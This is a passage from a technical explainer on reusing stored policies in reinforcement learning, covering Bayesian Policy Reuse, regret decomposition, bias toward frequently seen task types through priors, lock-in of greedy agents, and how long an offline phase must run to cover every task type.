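# Reusing learned policies across task distributions: transfer, regret and bias toward frequent task types

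## Solving an unknown task with a stored policy

Policy reuse is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent that meets an unfamiliar task can learn a new policy, which usually takes a great many attempts, or run one it learned earlier on another task. Reusing a policy makes sense when the task will end soon. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives two examples: a museum display that must adjust to a visitor's speech and gestures before the visitor leaves, and a base station that can send out only a few drone flights before poachers leave a wildlife reserve.

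The drawback is that the agent's performance now depends heavily on which tasks it has met, how often it met each, and how similar the new task is to them. Rosman and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, but understanding it requires knowing the method and some terminology.

### Tasks, policies and where the loss comes from

Suppose a baker rents a holiday kitchen with an oven she has never used. She has developed three routines, one each for fan ovens, gas ovens and old electric ovens that heat unevenly, and she remembers how each routine turned out in each type of oven. She is staying for a long weekend and can bake one loaf a day, three in total. Each morning she picks a routine, follows it to the end, and uses the look of the crust to reconsider which routine to use next. Trying each routine once would take the whole weekend.

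The rented oven is the *task*. Formally, a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The baker's three routines are policies, and together they make up the *policy library*. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, which for the baker is one loaf. The *return* of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects in one episode. The years before the holiday are the *offline phase*, in which the agent learns its policies and records how each one does on the kinds of task it knows. The weekend is the *online phase*, in which the agent picks one policy from the library for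 each trial and runs it for the whole episode.

Current robotics has the same division. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent cut demonstrations into skills, such as a grasp, and train several policies for each skill. The library then stays frozen, and at run time another agent picks policies from it and calls them one after another. On long tasks with objects in shifted positions, the system succeeded half the time, compared with 10% for a single policy trained on the full task. Jiang and colleagues distinguish failures of *coverage*, where the library holds no policy that works in the situation, from failures of *selection*, where it holds one but the agent doesn't pick it. When they kept the same library but hid the descriptions of what each policy depends on, success fell markedly. The whole drop came from worse selection,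 because coverage had not changed.

Rosman and colleagues measure selection losses only. Their *library regret* on a task is

library regret = U(best stored policy) − U(chosen policy),

where U is the return on the task at hand and "best" means best in hindsight. They average it over the few trials that the agent gets, so a trial that the agent spends on finding things out counts against it like any other. The optimal policy for the task, which may be nowhere in the library, does not appear in the formula. Put it in, and the full loss splits:

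U(optimal) − U(chosen) = [U(optimal) − U(best stored)] + [U(best stored) − U(chosen)]

full regret = library gap + library regret

The algebra is trivial, since it adds and subtracts the same number, but it means that library regret can be zero even when a routine outside the library would do better. Suppose the best of the baker's routines gives a loaf worth 6 out of 10 in the rented oven, and a routine made for that oven would give a 9. If she picks her best routine on the first morning and sticks with it, her library regret is zero all weekend, although her bread is three points worse than it could be.

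How much an agent loses by relying on stored policies depends on how long the task runs. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) study an agent that receives a set of policies and must find the best one while it acts. They prove a bound on its loss against the best policy in the set. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T and doesn't depend on the number of states. Against the optimal policy, there is a further loss of T(μ* − μ⁺), where μ* is the optimal policy's average reward per step and μ⁺ is that of the best policy in the set. If the task runs a hundred times longer, the bound on the first loss rises about tenfold, while the further loss rises a hundredfold. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that on a long task with a poor set, their algorithm can do worse than one that learns from scratch. Their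 simulation can't show this because the agent walks a grid that follows one of four sets of rules and receives the optimal policies for all four, which makes the further loss zero.

An agent can sometimes close the gap by combining its stored policies. In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) do this for new goals in grid worlds, without further interaction with the environment. When only immediate rewards count, the combined policies match those trained from scratch and occasionally beat them. They do worse on tasks that require longer planning. No method of combination can produce a step that the selected policies never recorded.

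Another approach is to choose carefully which policies to store. *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues, 2013) reduces a large collection of solved tasks to a small one, so that for every old task some retained policy has a regret below a tolerance ε. This bounds the regret on tasks the agent has already met, but not on a task unlike all of them.

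### How Bayesian Policy Reuse picks

The method of Rosman and colleagues treats the choice as a guess about what kind of task the agent is facing. It starts by grouping tasks into *types*. Two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same return on both, within ε:

|U(π on task i) − U(π on task j)| ≤ ε, for every stored policy π.

So a type is a small ball in the space of performances, and it depends on which policies are in the library. Two ovens that look nothing alike are one type if each of the baker's three routines works about as well in one as in the other, though adding a fourth routine might separate them into different types. Grouping lets the agent keep one representative task per type and drop the near-duplicates. This adds little regret if ε is small. Rosman and colleagues put the extra regret at ε at most, but their definition seems to allow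 2ε, since the best policy may do ε better on the actual task than on the representative while the chosen one does ε worse.

Before deployment, the agent builds two models for each pair of task type τ and policy π. The *performance model*, P(U | τ, π), is the distribution of returns when π runs on tasks of type τ. The *observation model*, P(σ | τ, π), is the distribution of signals from such runs. A *signal* σ is anything the agent observes during a run that carries information about how well policies do on the task. It may be the full record of states and actions, the individual rewards, or just the return at the end. Building the observation model requires generating tasks of each type, running every policy in the library on them, and fitting distributions to the resulting signals. This takes a lot of offline work and a teacher who knows each task's type.

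The return is the easiest signal to use, since the performance model already covers it, but it is a poor one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, point out that it is available only after the episode ends, and that two very different policies can get similar returns on a task. They instead use single transitions (state, action, reward, next state) as signals and fit a model of each known task's dynamics from a small number of samples.

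The last ingredient is the *prior*, a probability for each known type before the first trial. From there the agent goes round a loop. It picks a policy using its current *belief*, which at the start is just the prior, runs the policy for an episode, observes a signal, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in τ = P(σ | τ, π) × old belief in τ ÷ (the sum of that product over all known types)

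The agent's belief in a task type rises if that type made the observed signal likely and falls if it didn't. Running one policy therefore changes what the agent expects from all the others, so it doesn't need to try them all. The division at the end makes the beliefs add up to one across the *known* types, even if the new task resembles none of them.

The agent can use its belief about the task type to choose a policy in several ways. The greedy rule picks the policy with the highest expected return under the current belief. It may never try an informative policy, so in practice one adds an occasional random pick. Sampling the belief means drawing a task type according to its probability under the belief and running the best policy for that type, so the agent varies its choices less as it becomes more confident. Expected improvement, as the paper writes it, picks the policy most likely to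 beat the best return that the agent currently expects. Elsewhere the name usually refers to a rule that also weighs the size of the improvement. The knowledge gradient adds a bonus to each policy's expected return. The bonus is the amount by which one more run of the policy should raise the best expected return at the next trial, multiplied by the number of trials left, so information counts for more when more trials remain.

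Rosman and colleagues compare these rules and two others in larger simulations. The small example that opens their experiments shows more clearly how the method works.

### The robot golfer

A robot has three shots at a hole a fixed distance away, which its sensors are too weak to measure. It always swings the same way, so each of its four clubs is a policy. The 3-wood carries 215 yards on average, the 3-iron 180, the 6-iron 150 and the 9-iron 115, with standard deviations between 4 and 8 yards. The return is minus the distance between ball and hole. The robot's task types are the four holes it practised on at length in its offline phase, at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. After each shot it can tell only roughly where the ball stopped, such as "between 20 and 50 yards too far".

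The new hole is 179 yards away, which matches none of the four. The prior is uniform. The paper has the robot open with the 3-wood, and the ball goes 35 yards too far, so the signal is "20 to 50 yards long". The averages and standard deviations are enough to redo the update by hand:

| Known hole | Where the 3-wood lands on average | Chance of the signal | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
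| 110 yards | 105 yards long | almost 0 | 25% | almost 0 |
| 150 yards | 65 yards long | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| 170 yards | 45 yards long | 73% | 25% | 96% |
| 220 yards | 5 yards short | 0.1% | 25% | 0.1% |

Under that belief, the 3-iron has an expected miss of about 11 yards, and the next best club, the 6-iron, almost 20. The robot takes the 3-iron for its second shot, and the ball stops 13 yards past the hole. It uses the 3-iron again for its third shot and gets within about 4 yards. No club in the bag suits a 179-yard hole better, so the robot had the right club from the second shot on. In the paper's figures, the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one type has all the probability, drops from 1.39 to 0.22 after the first shot and to 0.00 after the second. Over 100 random holes, the robot was on average within 10 to 15 yards of the hole by its second shot.

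The paper assumes that the robot opens with the 3-wood. A strictly greedy robot would choose the 6-iron, which has the smallest expected miss, about 34 yards, when all four holes are equally likely. The choice of opening shot doesn't change how the update works. By the third shot the entropy is zero, so the robot assigns all its probability to the 170-yard hole, although the actual hole is nine yards further away. Zero entropy in this method shows only that one known type fits much better than the other known types, and that type may still fit poorly.

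The same clubs show the library gap in yards. If the hole is 197.5 yards away, exactly halfway between the distances of the 3-iron and the 3-wood, the robot will miss by 17 or 18 yards on average with either club. Its library regret is practically zero. A swing that carried 197.5 yards with the usual scatter would miss by about 6 yards, so the library gap is more than 11 yards per shot, and better club choice cannot remove that gap.

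### An older meaning of the term

Fernández and Veloso had earlier used the phrase "policy reuse" in a different sense. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, an agent learning a new policy uses its old ones to guide exploration. At any point it can follow what it has learned so far about the new task, try a random action, or do what an old policy would do.

*Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) describes how an agent can use old policies to guide it while it learns a new one. In a typical setting, the agent follows an old policy with certainty at the start of an episode, and the probability then falls by 5% with every step, reaching a half after about 14 steps. The agent also learns which policy to follow, old or new, by tracking how much reward each one brings in when it is used.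 In one run on a simulated office floor, the most useful old policy reached an average reward of about 0.15 per episode, while the other three stayed below 0.05. The new policy overtook them all and had passed 0.3 by episode 500, after which the agent rarely used the old ones.

For an agent that also learns a new policy, the library gap is temporary. It shrinks as the new policy improves, but this takes hundreds of episodes. The robot golfer has only three shots and is limited to its four clubs. Rosman and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that they do not expect their agent to have time to learn a full policy, so it has to rely on the stored ones.

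Whether an agent can learn a new policy or only select a stored one also matters when the library contains nothing suitable. Fernández and Veloso found that, with no similar policy in store, their agent learned about as fast as a greedy learner starting from nothing. In the same office, a learner with more random exploration did better than the greedy one, so the useless library may have hindered the agent. An agent that can only select has no new policy to fall back on. Liu and colleagues criticise Bayesian Policy Reuse because its fixed library may lack a suitable policy, and on an unknown task this can result in *negative transfer*, where reusing old behaviour does worse than learning without it. They address this by letting the library grow.

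*Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026) reviews 15 studies of neural-network agents from both traditions. The good results are concentrated where the old and new tasks share a lot of structure, or where the method explicitly checks when to reuse. One person did all the screening and coding, and the studies often leave the earlier training out of the comparison, so the review is decent evidence about when reuse works but weak evidence about how much it saves. It does suggest that success depends heavily on how closely the new task resembles earlier ones, which is the subject of the footnote.

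### The footnote

The footnote hangs on a sentence about what the belief stands for. Rosman and colleagues picture the returns of all stored policies on one task as a curve. The agent knows such curves only for the types it has met. The method, they write, implicitly assumes that these curves span all the possible ones, so that performance on any new task is "a weighted average of the responses of the previously-solved types". The belief supplies the weights:

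expected return of π on the new task ≈ the sum, over known types τ, of belief in τ × expected return of π on τ

This is a strong assumption, and the golf example already violates it. On the four practice holes, the 3-iron misses by roughly 70, 30, 11 and 40 yards on average. On the 179-yard hole, it misses by about 6. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so no weights can produce 6 from those four numbers. The robot still picks the right club because it only needs to rank the clubs correctly, and here it does. The ranking may not hold on tasks further from the known ones.

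According to the footnote, modelling a new task this way creates a bias "toward the types that have been seen more often before". The golf example cannot show this bias because its prior is uniform. But if the robot had encountered 150-yard holes twenty times as often as 170-yard ones, and its prior matched those frequencies, the same first shot would lead it to choose the 6-iron, which would leave the ball about 29 yards short. How much such a prior harms performance in general depends on how informative the signals are and on whether task types keep occurring about as often as they did before. If they do, it makes sense to favour the common types.

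The second sentence assumes that the agent faces a "benign" environment and that its training before deployment lasted long enough for it to meet all the "necessary" types. The paper defines neither term. In the golf experiment, this training is long enough by design, because the practice holes range from 110 to 220 yards and the 100 test holes from 120 to 220. The assumption of a benign environment fits poorly with the poaching problem in the introduction, which the paper itself calls adversarial. Poachers who learned where the drones usually go would have good reason to go elsewhere.

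The three claims are that the agent favors frequent task types, that nothing in its environment exploits this bias, and that its past was long enough to supply what it needs. All three can be tested using theorems about priors and sampling, simulations of policy libraries, games against adaptive opponents, training runs that vary how rare a task is, laboratory studies of people, and experiments on language models with and without a memory. None of these settles much alone, so each claim must hold up under more than one of them.

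## What theory says about a prior built from past tasks

An agent that has seen nineteen tasks of one type for every task of another will tend to mistake the rare type for the common one. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* acknowledges this bias in a footnote but doesn't explain its cause. Frequency can influence the agent through the prior, the number of entries in the library, and the quality of the models, so correcting one of these may not correct the others.

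### Where frequency enters

Bias toward frequent task types can enter most obviously through the *prior weight* of each type. A designer can count how often each type came up offline and use those shares as the starting probabilities, so a type that made up 95% of past tasks starts at 95%. The method doesn't require this. Rosman and colleagues leave the prior to the user, and suggest replacing their robot golfer's uniform prior with one based on a rough guess at the distance to the hole.

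A uniform prior still favours frequent task types if the library holds near-duplicates. Suppose the baker keeps one entry for every oven she has used, nineteen fan ovens and one gas oven, and gives each entry a probability of 5%. The fan ovens together then have 95%, the same as if she had set the prior by frequency. Merging near-duplicates by clustering, as Mahmud and colleagues do, removes much of this effect, but perhaps not all. The types depend on which policies are in the library, so a baker with ten routines for fan ovens and one for gas ovens will notice differences among fan ovens that she would miss among gas ovens. Her fan ovens therefore split into more types, so a uniform prior over types still favours them.

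Rare types also tend to have worse models, because the agent has fewer offline runs to fit them to. Suppose the right policy for a rare type succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent ran it only three times. There is a 73% chance that all three runs succeeded, in which case a model that uses the observed frequencies as probabilities gives failure a probability of zero. In deployment, each trial of that policy still has a 10% chance of failing, and the first failure reduces the agent's belief in the rare type to zero, where no later evidence can raise it. This is very unlikely to happen to a common type with a thousand runs. Adding a small count to every possible signal prevents the zero, but the estimate is still poor.

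Uneven data are hard to avoid when the earlier agent was trying to earn rewards. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) examines this in a *bandit*, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Choosing among stored policies has the same form. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent collects the old task's data while seeking reward for 2,000 rounds. An option with an average reward of 0.40 in the old task gets few samples, even though it is the best option in the new task, with an average of 0.60.

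Most of the theory concerns prior weight, and it applies to near-duplicates as well.

### A delayed switch

Suppose 95% of past tasks were type A and 5% were type B, and an agent has one stored policy for each type. Each policy succeeds 90% of the time on its own type and 30% of the time on the other. The agent chooses greedily and observes only success or failure, and the new task is type B.

The agent starts with A's policy, because under its prior it expects that policy to succeed 87% of the time and B's policy only 33%. Each result then shifts its belief. The shifts are easiest to follow in *log-odds*, here the natural logarithm of the belief in A divided by the belief in B, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition:

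- A success is three times as likely under A as under B (90% against 30%), so it adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10.
- A failure is seven times as likely under B as under A (70% against 10%), so it subtracts ln 7 ≈ 1.95.

On a task of type B, A's policy fails 70% of the time. The average trial therefore moves the log-odds towards B by 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ 1.03. They start at ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94, and the greedy agent switches once they fall below zero, where the two types are equally likely. This takes about 2.94 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 2.9, so roughly three trials. If B's past share had been 0.1%, the log-odds would start at ln 999 ≈ 6.91, and the switch would take about seven trials. The general rule is

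trials before the switch ≈ ln(prior odds against the true type) ÷ information per trial,

where the information per trial is the average shift in the log-odds towards the truth. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The number of trials needed varies around this figure from run to run. With a 5% share for B, the first two trials both fail in 49% of runs, and the agent switches after the second. In the other runs it needs at least four trials. The exact average is nearly four, about one more than the rule gives, because the failure that triggers the switch usually moves the log-odds well past zero.

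The delay grows only logarithmically as B becomes rarer, so making B fifty times rarer adds only about four trials. A richer signal would shorten the delay by giving more information per trial. But if this task ended after three trials, like the robot golfer's, the agent would use the right policy at most once, and in just over half of all runs not at all.

Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, prove a similarly shaped lower bound for a learner that is confident in the wrong option and never prefers an option it thinks less likely to be best. On some bandit, the learner's loss before it can reliably identify the right option must grow in proportion to the prior log-odds. In their example, a chemotherapy drug has eight possible doses. The prior puts 80% on a dose that is wrong for the patient, and one step in dose changes the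 chance of hitting the target range by 20 percentage points. The loss before identifying the right dose with 99% confidence is then equivalent to at least 30 cycles at a wrong dose, while a course of treatment in their simulation has 12 cycles. Only about a third of that loss comes from the misplaced prior. The rest comes from requiring 99% confidence, whereas the greedy agent switches as soon as B looks more likely than A.

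### A switch that never comes

The delay stays short because A's policy does badly on type B, so running it reveals the mistake. Now suppose that A's policy succeeds half the time on either type, while B's policy succeeds 90% of the time on B and 10% on A. Types A and B again make up 95% and 5% of past tasks.

The greedy agent expects a 50% success rate from A's policy and 14% from B's, so it runs A's. A's policy is equally likely to succeed on either type, so the information per trial is zero and the agent's belief that the task is type B stays at 5% however long the task lasts. It therefore never tries B's policy, and on a task of type B it loses 0.4 successes in every episode. The delay rule is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by zero.

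An agent that uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a task type from its belief and runs that type's policy, does not stay stuck on A's policy. It has a 5% chance of drawing type B in each episode, so it first tries B's policy in about the 20th episode on average. One success with that policy raises its belief in B from 5% to 32%, and a second raises it to 81%. Even if a greedy agent had one success with B's policy, it would go back to A's, because 32% is below the 50% at which it switches.

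The same trap occurs in pricing. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct and always sets the price that looks best for the next customer. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give a 50% chance at a price of 1, so sales at that price can't show which curve is correct. If the seller puts two-thirds of the probability on the second curve, 1 is also the price with the highest expected revenue. The seller charges it forever and learns nothing, although the best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. They also show that prices can drift to the uninformative one from other starting beliefs. Under their two modified versions of the rule, the total expected loss stays below a fixed amount however many customers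 arrive. The central step in their proof is showing that a seller who keeps a minimum distance from uninformative prices finds the true curve exponentially fast.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck. Their learner has no prior. It fits a model to a few initial samples and then always takes the option that looks best. It can fail permanently if and only if the true situation has a *decoy*, meaning another possible situation whose best option is inferior in the true one but has the same average reward in both. In the lock-in example, type A is a decoy for type B, because A's policy is best on A, second-best on B, and succeeds half the time on both. The delay example has no decoy, because the success rate of A's policy drops from 90% on A to 30% on B. If there is a decoy, the probability of getting stuck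 is positive but may be very small. Without one, the learner's total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

An agent with a policy library can tell two task types apart only if the signal it observes differs between them. Two types may give the same return but different trajectories. Similarly, two ovens may bake equally good loaves while one browns the crust unevenly, and a baker can tell them apart by looking at the crust. Lock-in is therefore less of a danger for an agent that records whole trajectories than for one that sees only its return.

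A learner can stay wrong even when no policy is exactly uninformative. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a learner whose action can take any value in a range, such as an advertiser setting a budget. Sales equal an unknown baseline plus an unknown slope times the budget, with random noise. The advertiser can learn the slope only if the budget varies, and the budget depends on what the advertiser already believes. As the belief settles, the budget changes less, which yields less information, so the belief settles further. Kaji and colleagues prove that under mild conditions on a smooth decision rule, such a learner almost never finds the true values, even though its model is correct and its prior excludes nothing. If the prior is concentrated closely enough around one of the wrong values where beliefs can settle,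 the belief stays near that value with a probability as close to one as desired. The result doesn't carry over directly to a library of four golf clubs, which doesn't offer a continuous range of actions, but it would matter if the agent could tune its stored policies.

An agent that samples from its belief escapes lock-in, but rarity increases its loss much more than in the delay example. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015), the hardest case is structured like the lock-in example. One option succeeds half the time whatever the truth, and the other succeeds slightly more or slightly less often. If the prior gives the truth a probability p, the worst-case loss over T trials grows as √(T/p). Making a type a hundred times rarer can therefore multiply the loss by ten, whereas in the delay example it would add four or five trials. The proof guarantees only a small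 minimum for the worst-case loss, about 0.6 of a success over 1,000 trials when p is 5%, so the result is useful mainly for showing how fast the loss grows.

Liu and Li's proof also shows which runs cause the loss. Averaged over all possible runs, one divided by the agent's belief in the true model stays constant as the agent learns. With a prior of 5%, that average stays at 20. In most runs the belief eventually climbs towards 100%, and the ratio falls to about one. A few runs must then have beliefs far below 5% to keep the average at 20. In those runs, early bad luck made the right policy look poor, so the agent rarely tries it again.

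### Average loss and the loss on rare types

The prior is still correct if deployment brings A and B in the same 95:5 ratio as the past, and then no agent that doesn't know the type can beat the average return of one that plans optimally with it. Even in the lock-in example, the agent is right not to try B's policy when the task is short. One try loses an average of 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 successes. Even if the try revealed the type with certainty, it would gain 0.4 successes per remaining episode in 5% of tasks, or 0.02 per episode on average, so it can't make up that loss unless at least 18 episodes remain.

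Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, show that if the prior is correct, Thompson sampling's average regret over n trials with K options is at most 14√(nK), whatever the prior's shape. So a correct but lopsided prior does no special harm on average. The bound gives no information for very short tasks because, with two policies and rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds the largest possible regret until the task has lasted 392 trials.

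Average regret can be low even when regret on one task type is high. In the lock-in example, the greedy agent's *average regret* is only 0.02 per episode, but its *per-type regret* is zero on A and 0.4 on B, which makes up 5% of tasks. Liu and Li note that because the average weights each type's regret by its probability, the regret on one type can be as large as the average regret divided by that type's prior. For a type with a prior of 5%, this is twenty times the average.

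*Worst-case regret* is the loss on the task type where loss is highest, regardless of how common that type is. For a single episode of the lock-in task, the agent can minimise it by tossing a coin to choose between the two policies, which gives an expected loss of 0.2 on either type. This lowers the worst case from 0.4 to 0.2 but raises the average from 0.02 to 0.2. Minimax training, which minimises loss on the least favourable mix of tasks, similarly lowers worst-case loss while raising average loss.

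Average performance is the natural measure when one party bears all the gains and losses. A warehouse robot that does badly on 5% of parcels, for example, may still be worth using for its owner. The average is harder to defend when the rare task type always affects the same people. In the dosing example, a patient who lacks the enzyme that clears the drug gets no benefit from the average patient's good result.

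### How much a wrong prior can cost

The case for a frequency-based prior also assumes that frequencies stay the same. If they change, the mismatch can matter when a task is short, as Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. Their example is a news site that gets only a few chances to recommend an article before the visitor leaves. The old argument that the mismatch hardly matters relies on having enough evidence to eventually correct any prior that gives the truth some probability, and a short task may not provide it.

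They bound the loss for any number of trials. Let H be the number of trials, B the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two options, and TV the *total-variation distance* between the true prior and the one the agent uses. This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one prior into the other. If the past had 95% A and 5% B while deployment has 80% and 20%, it is 0.15. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior then earns less than Thompson sampling with the right one by at most

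2 × H² × TV × B.

The proof compares two agents that face the same tasks, one with each prior:

1. Thompson sampling picks an option from a single draw of its belief. If the beliefs of the two agents differ by some distance after the same history, the probabilities of their next choices differ by no more than that.
2. Evidence can push the two beliefs apart in some histories, but averaged over the histories that the true prior produces, they differ by at most 2 × TV at every step.
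3. Adding this up over H trials, the chance that the two agents ever act differently is at most 2 × H × TV.
4. Once they differ, they may differ for the whole task, which costs at most H × B. The product of the two is the bound.

One factor of H thus counts the opportunities to diverge, and the other counts how long a divergence can last.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the tasks, the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They construct a problem with a great many options, one of which gives a reward of nearly 1 while the others give almost nothing. An extra, special option has a small chance ε of being the best. If it isn't, its tiny reward identifies the option that is. An agent with the right prior tries the special option with a probability of about ε per trial, and once it has, it can choose the best option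 for the rest of the task. An agent whose prior gives the special option no chance of being best never tries it and keeps guessing. The priors differ by only ε, but the difference in reward is about εH²/2. Simchowitz and colleagues call the construction "rather contrived", and few real libraries hold a policy whose bad result reveals the right one.

The bound quickly becomes vacuous, because an agent can lose at most H × B over a whole task and the bound reaches that maximum once 2 × H × TV reaches 1. This happens at the fourth trial with a distance of 0.15, and at the fiftieth with a distance of 0.01. For the robot golfer's three shots, the bound is informative only if the two priors differ by less than 1/6. It also limits only the average loss under the true frequencies, so the agent may do much worse on a rare type.

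The result doesn't cover greedy choice because step 1 of the proof requires that a small change in belief cause only a proportionally small change in behaviour. A greedy agent that assigns A a probability of 50.1% runs A's policy every time, while one that assigns it 49.9% never does. In the lock-in example, if the task is of type B, the second agent gathers evidence from B's policy and the first never learns anything, even though their priors are almost identical. A greedy rule that estimates its averages from k random draws from the belief does satisfy the condition, but its bound is k times larger, so the bound becomes useless as k grows and the rule approaches exact greedy choice.

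Later work confirms that the harm from a bad prior can persist. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) proves a regret bound for an agent that uses a learned model in place of a hand-written prior. The bound includes a per-period penalty for an imperfect model that doesn't vanish however long the task runs. According to the paper, the familiar results in which such penalties vanish assume spread-out priors, which make the agent explore every option enough. The danger is greatest when the prior assigns too low a probability to the best option being best.

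Shufaro and colleagues also report that a small shift between the training and deployment distributions can halve the information that a prior carries about the best policy. Their printed inequality is too weak to show this, because the upper limit it puts on the remaining information is the average of the original information and the logarithm of the number of policies, which is never below the original information.

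By contrast, *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) finds that moderate errors in the prior do little harm. The paper tunes an experiment for options whose average rewards have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15, then changes the true mean and spread. The loss stays small over a wide range, including standard deviations from 0.09 to 0.21. Priors this broad leave every option a fair chance of being best, so the result is consistent with the more pessimistic findings, but it doesn't extend to a task type with a prior probability of 5% or less.

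### Flattening the prior

An obvious remedy is to make the prior less lopsided than the past. The agent can use a uniform prior, or go part of the way by taking the square root of each share and rescaling, which turns 95:5 into about 81:19. The delay example gives the price of each choice. The table shows the expected number of successes that a greedy agent loses over three trials, out of a possible 1.8, if it breaks ties by tossing a coin:

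| Prior used by the agent | Loss on type A | Loss on type B | Average loss if the true ratio is 95:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95:5, as in the past | 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| 81:19, square root | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 50:50, uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The uniform prior cuts the loss on B by two-thirds, but the loss on A rises from almost zero to 0.50 and the average loss rises sixfold. Most of that increase comes from the first trial, where the agent runs the wrong policy half the time. The square-root prior is a much better tradeoff, since it removes a third of the loss on B and adds 0.04 to the average.

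Flattening the prior protects against a change in task frequencies. In this example, the square-root prior does better than the past shares once B makes up more than about 12.5% of deployment tasks, and the uniform prior does so once B exceeds a third. The uniform prior beats the square-root prior only when B exceeds 46%. A designer who thinks B might go from 5% to 15% should therefore flatten partly, and should flatten completely only if they expect nearly equal shares. These thresholds are specific to this example, but partial flattening is likely to be the better choice elsewhere too, because it shortens the delay on B without changing the opening choice, as long as A remains the favourite.

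Some of the loss in the bottom row would occur under any prior, because the agent has more to find out when the types really are equally common. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves a version of this for bandits whose rewards depend linearly on unknown quantities with a Gaussian prior. In that setting, any method incurs some initial regret, which grows with the spread of the true prior.

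The dosing simulation by Shufaro and colleagues gives some idea of how much a biased prior increases regret in a less artificial setting. Over 11 treatment cycles, a Thompson sampler with a uniform prior over the eight doses had a regret of 3.07, averaged over 10,000 simulated patients. With a prior from a simplified model of how the body clears the drug, adjusted to one blood test per patient, the regret was 1.66. When they fitted the model to an unrepresentative part of the population, the regret rose to at most 1.83, still much lower than with the uniform prior. But the biased priors were still roughly right, and they included a measurement from the patient being treated, which past frequencies alone don't provide.

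Flattening the prior does little to prevent lock-in. With the square-root prior, the greedy agent in that example expects a success rate of 25% from B's policy and 50% from A's, so it still never tries B's. Only a prior of at least 50% for B would change its choice, and the agent would then often start type A tasks with a policy that succeeds one time in ten. Flattening does help an agent that samples from its belief, which first tries B's policy around the fifth or sixth episode instead of about the 20th. But that agent also runs B's policy more often on type A, which lowers its expected success rate by 0.4 each time. Making a small share of choices at random would give the greedy agent the exploration it lacks under any prior.

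An agent can keep several candidate priors and use evidence to choose between them, rather than fix one in advance. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) analyses such a method, and its guarantee assumes that the true prior is among the candidates. Keeping several candidates adds nothing for a single task with a short list of types, because an agent that gives equal weight to 95:5 and 50:50 is in the same position as one with a prior of 72.5:27.5. It helps over a series of tasks, because each task gives some evidence about the current type frequencies.

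Simchowitz and colleagues analyse how an agent can learn the prior from such a series. In their settings, halving the distance between the estimated prior and the true one takes about four times as many tasks. In a simulation with six options and ten trials per task, the agent spent 5,000 tasks on exploration before its learned prior performed about as well as the true one. Learning only the average reward of each option was quicker but levelled off at a much lower reward, because the agent missed how the options were related. A museum display with hundreds of visitors a day could gather that much experience, but a baker on a long weekend couldn't and would have to decide in advance how much to rely on past tasks.

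Flattening the prior does not remove near-duplicate entries or improve poor models, and none of these priors can give weight to a task type that never appeared in the offline phase.

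## What theory says about the coverage of the offline phase

Rosman and colleagues assume that the offline phase includes every "necessary" task type. How long the phase must be to do this depends mostly on the rarest necessary type. Even if the phase is long enough, the agent must also collect useful data from the tasks it meets and keep policies that will work on others.

### How many tasks are enough

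A formula for the length comes from Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent faces a long series of tasks, each drawn at random from the same C types, which may differ in rewards, dynamics or both. At first it learns every task from scratch and groups the ones that turn out alike. After that it works out which known type it is facing and reuses what it learned. The switch should come only once every type has turned up, so Brunskill and Li assume that each type has a probability of at least p_min. The length of the opening phase then follows in three steps:

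1. A type with probability p_min or more stays away from a single task with probability at most 1 − p_min. It stays away from n tasks in a row with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−p_min × n).
2. The chance that at least one of the C types is missing can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, C × e^(−p_min × n). This step is called the union bound.
3. Setting that sum equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives n = ln(C/δ) ÷ p_min.

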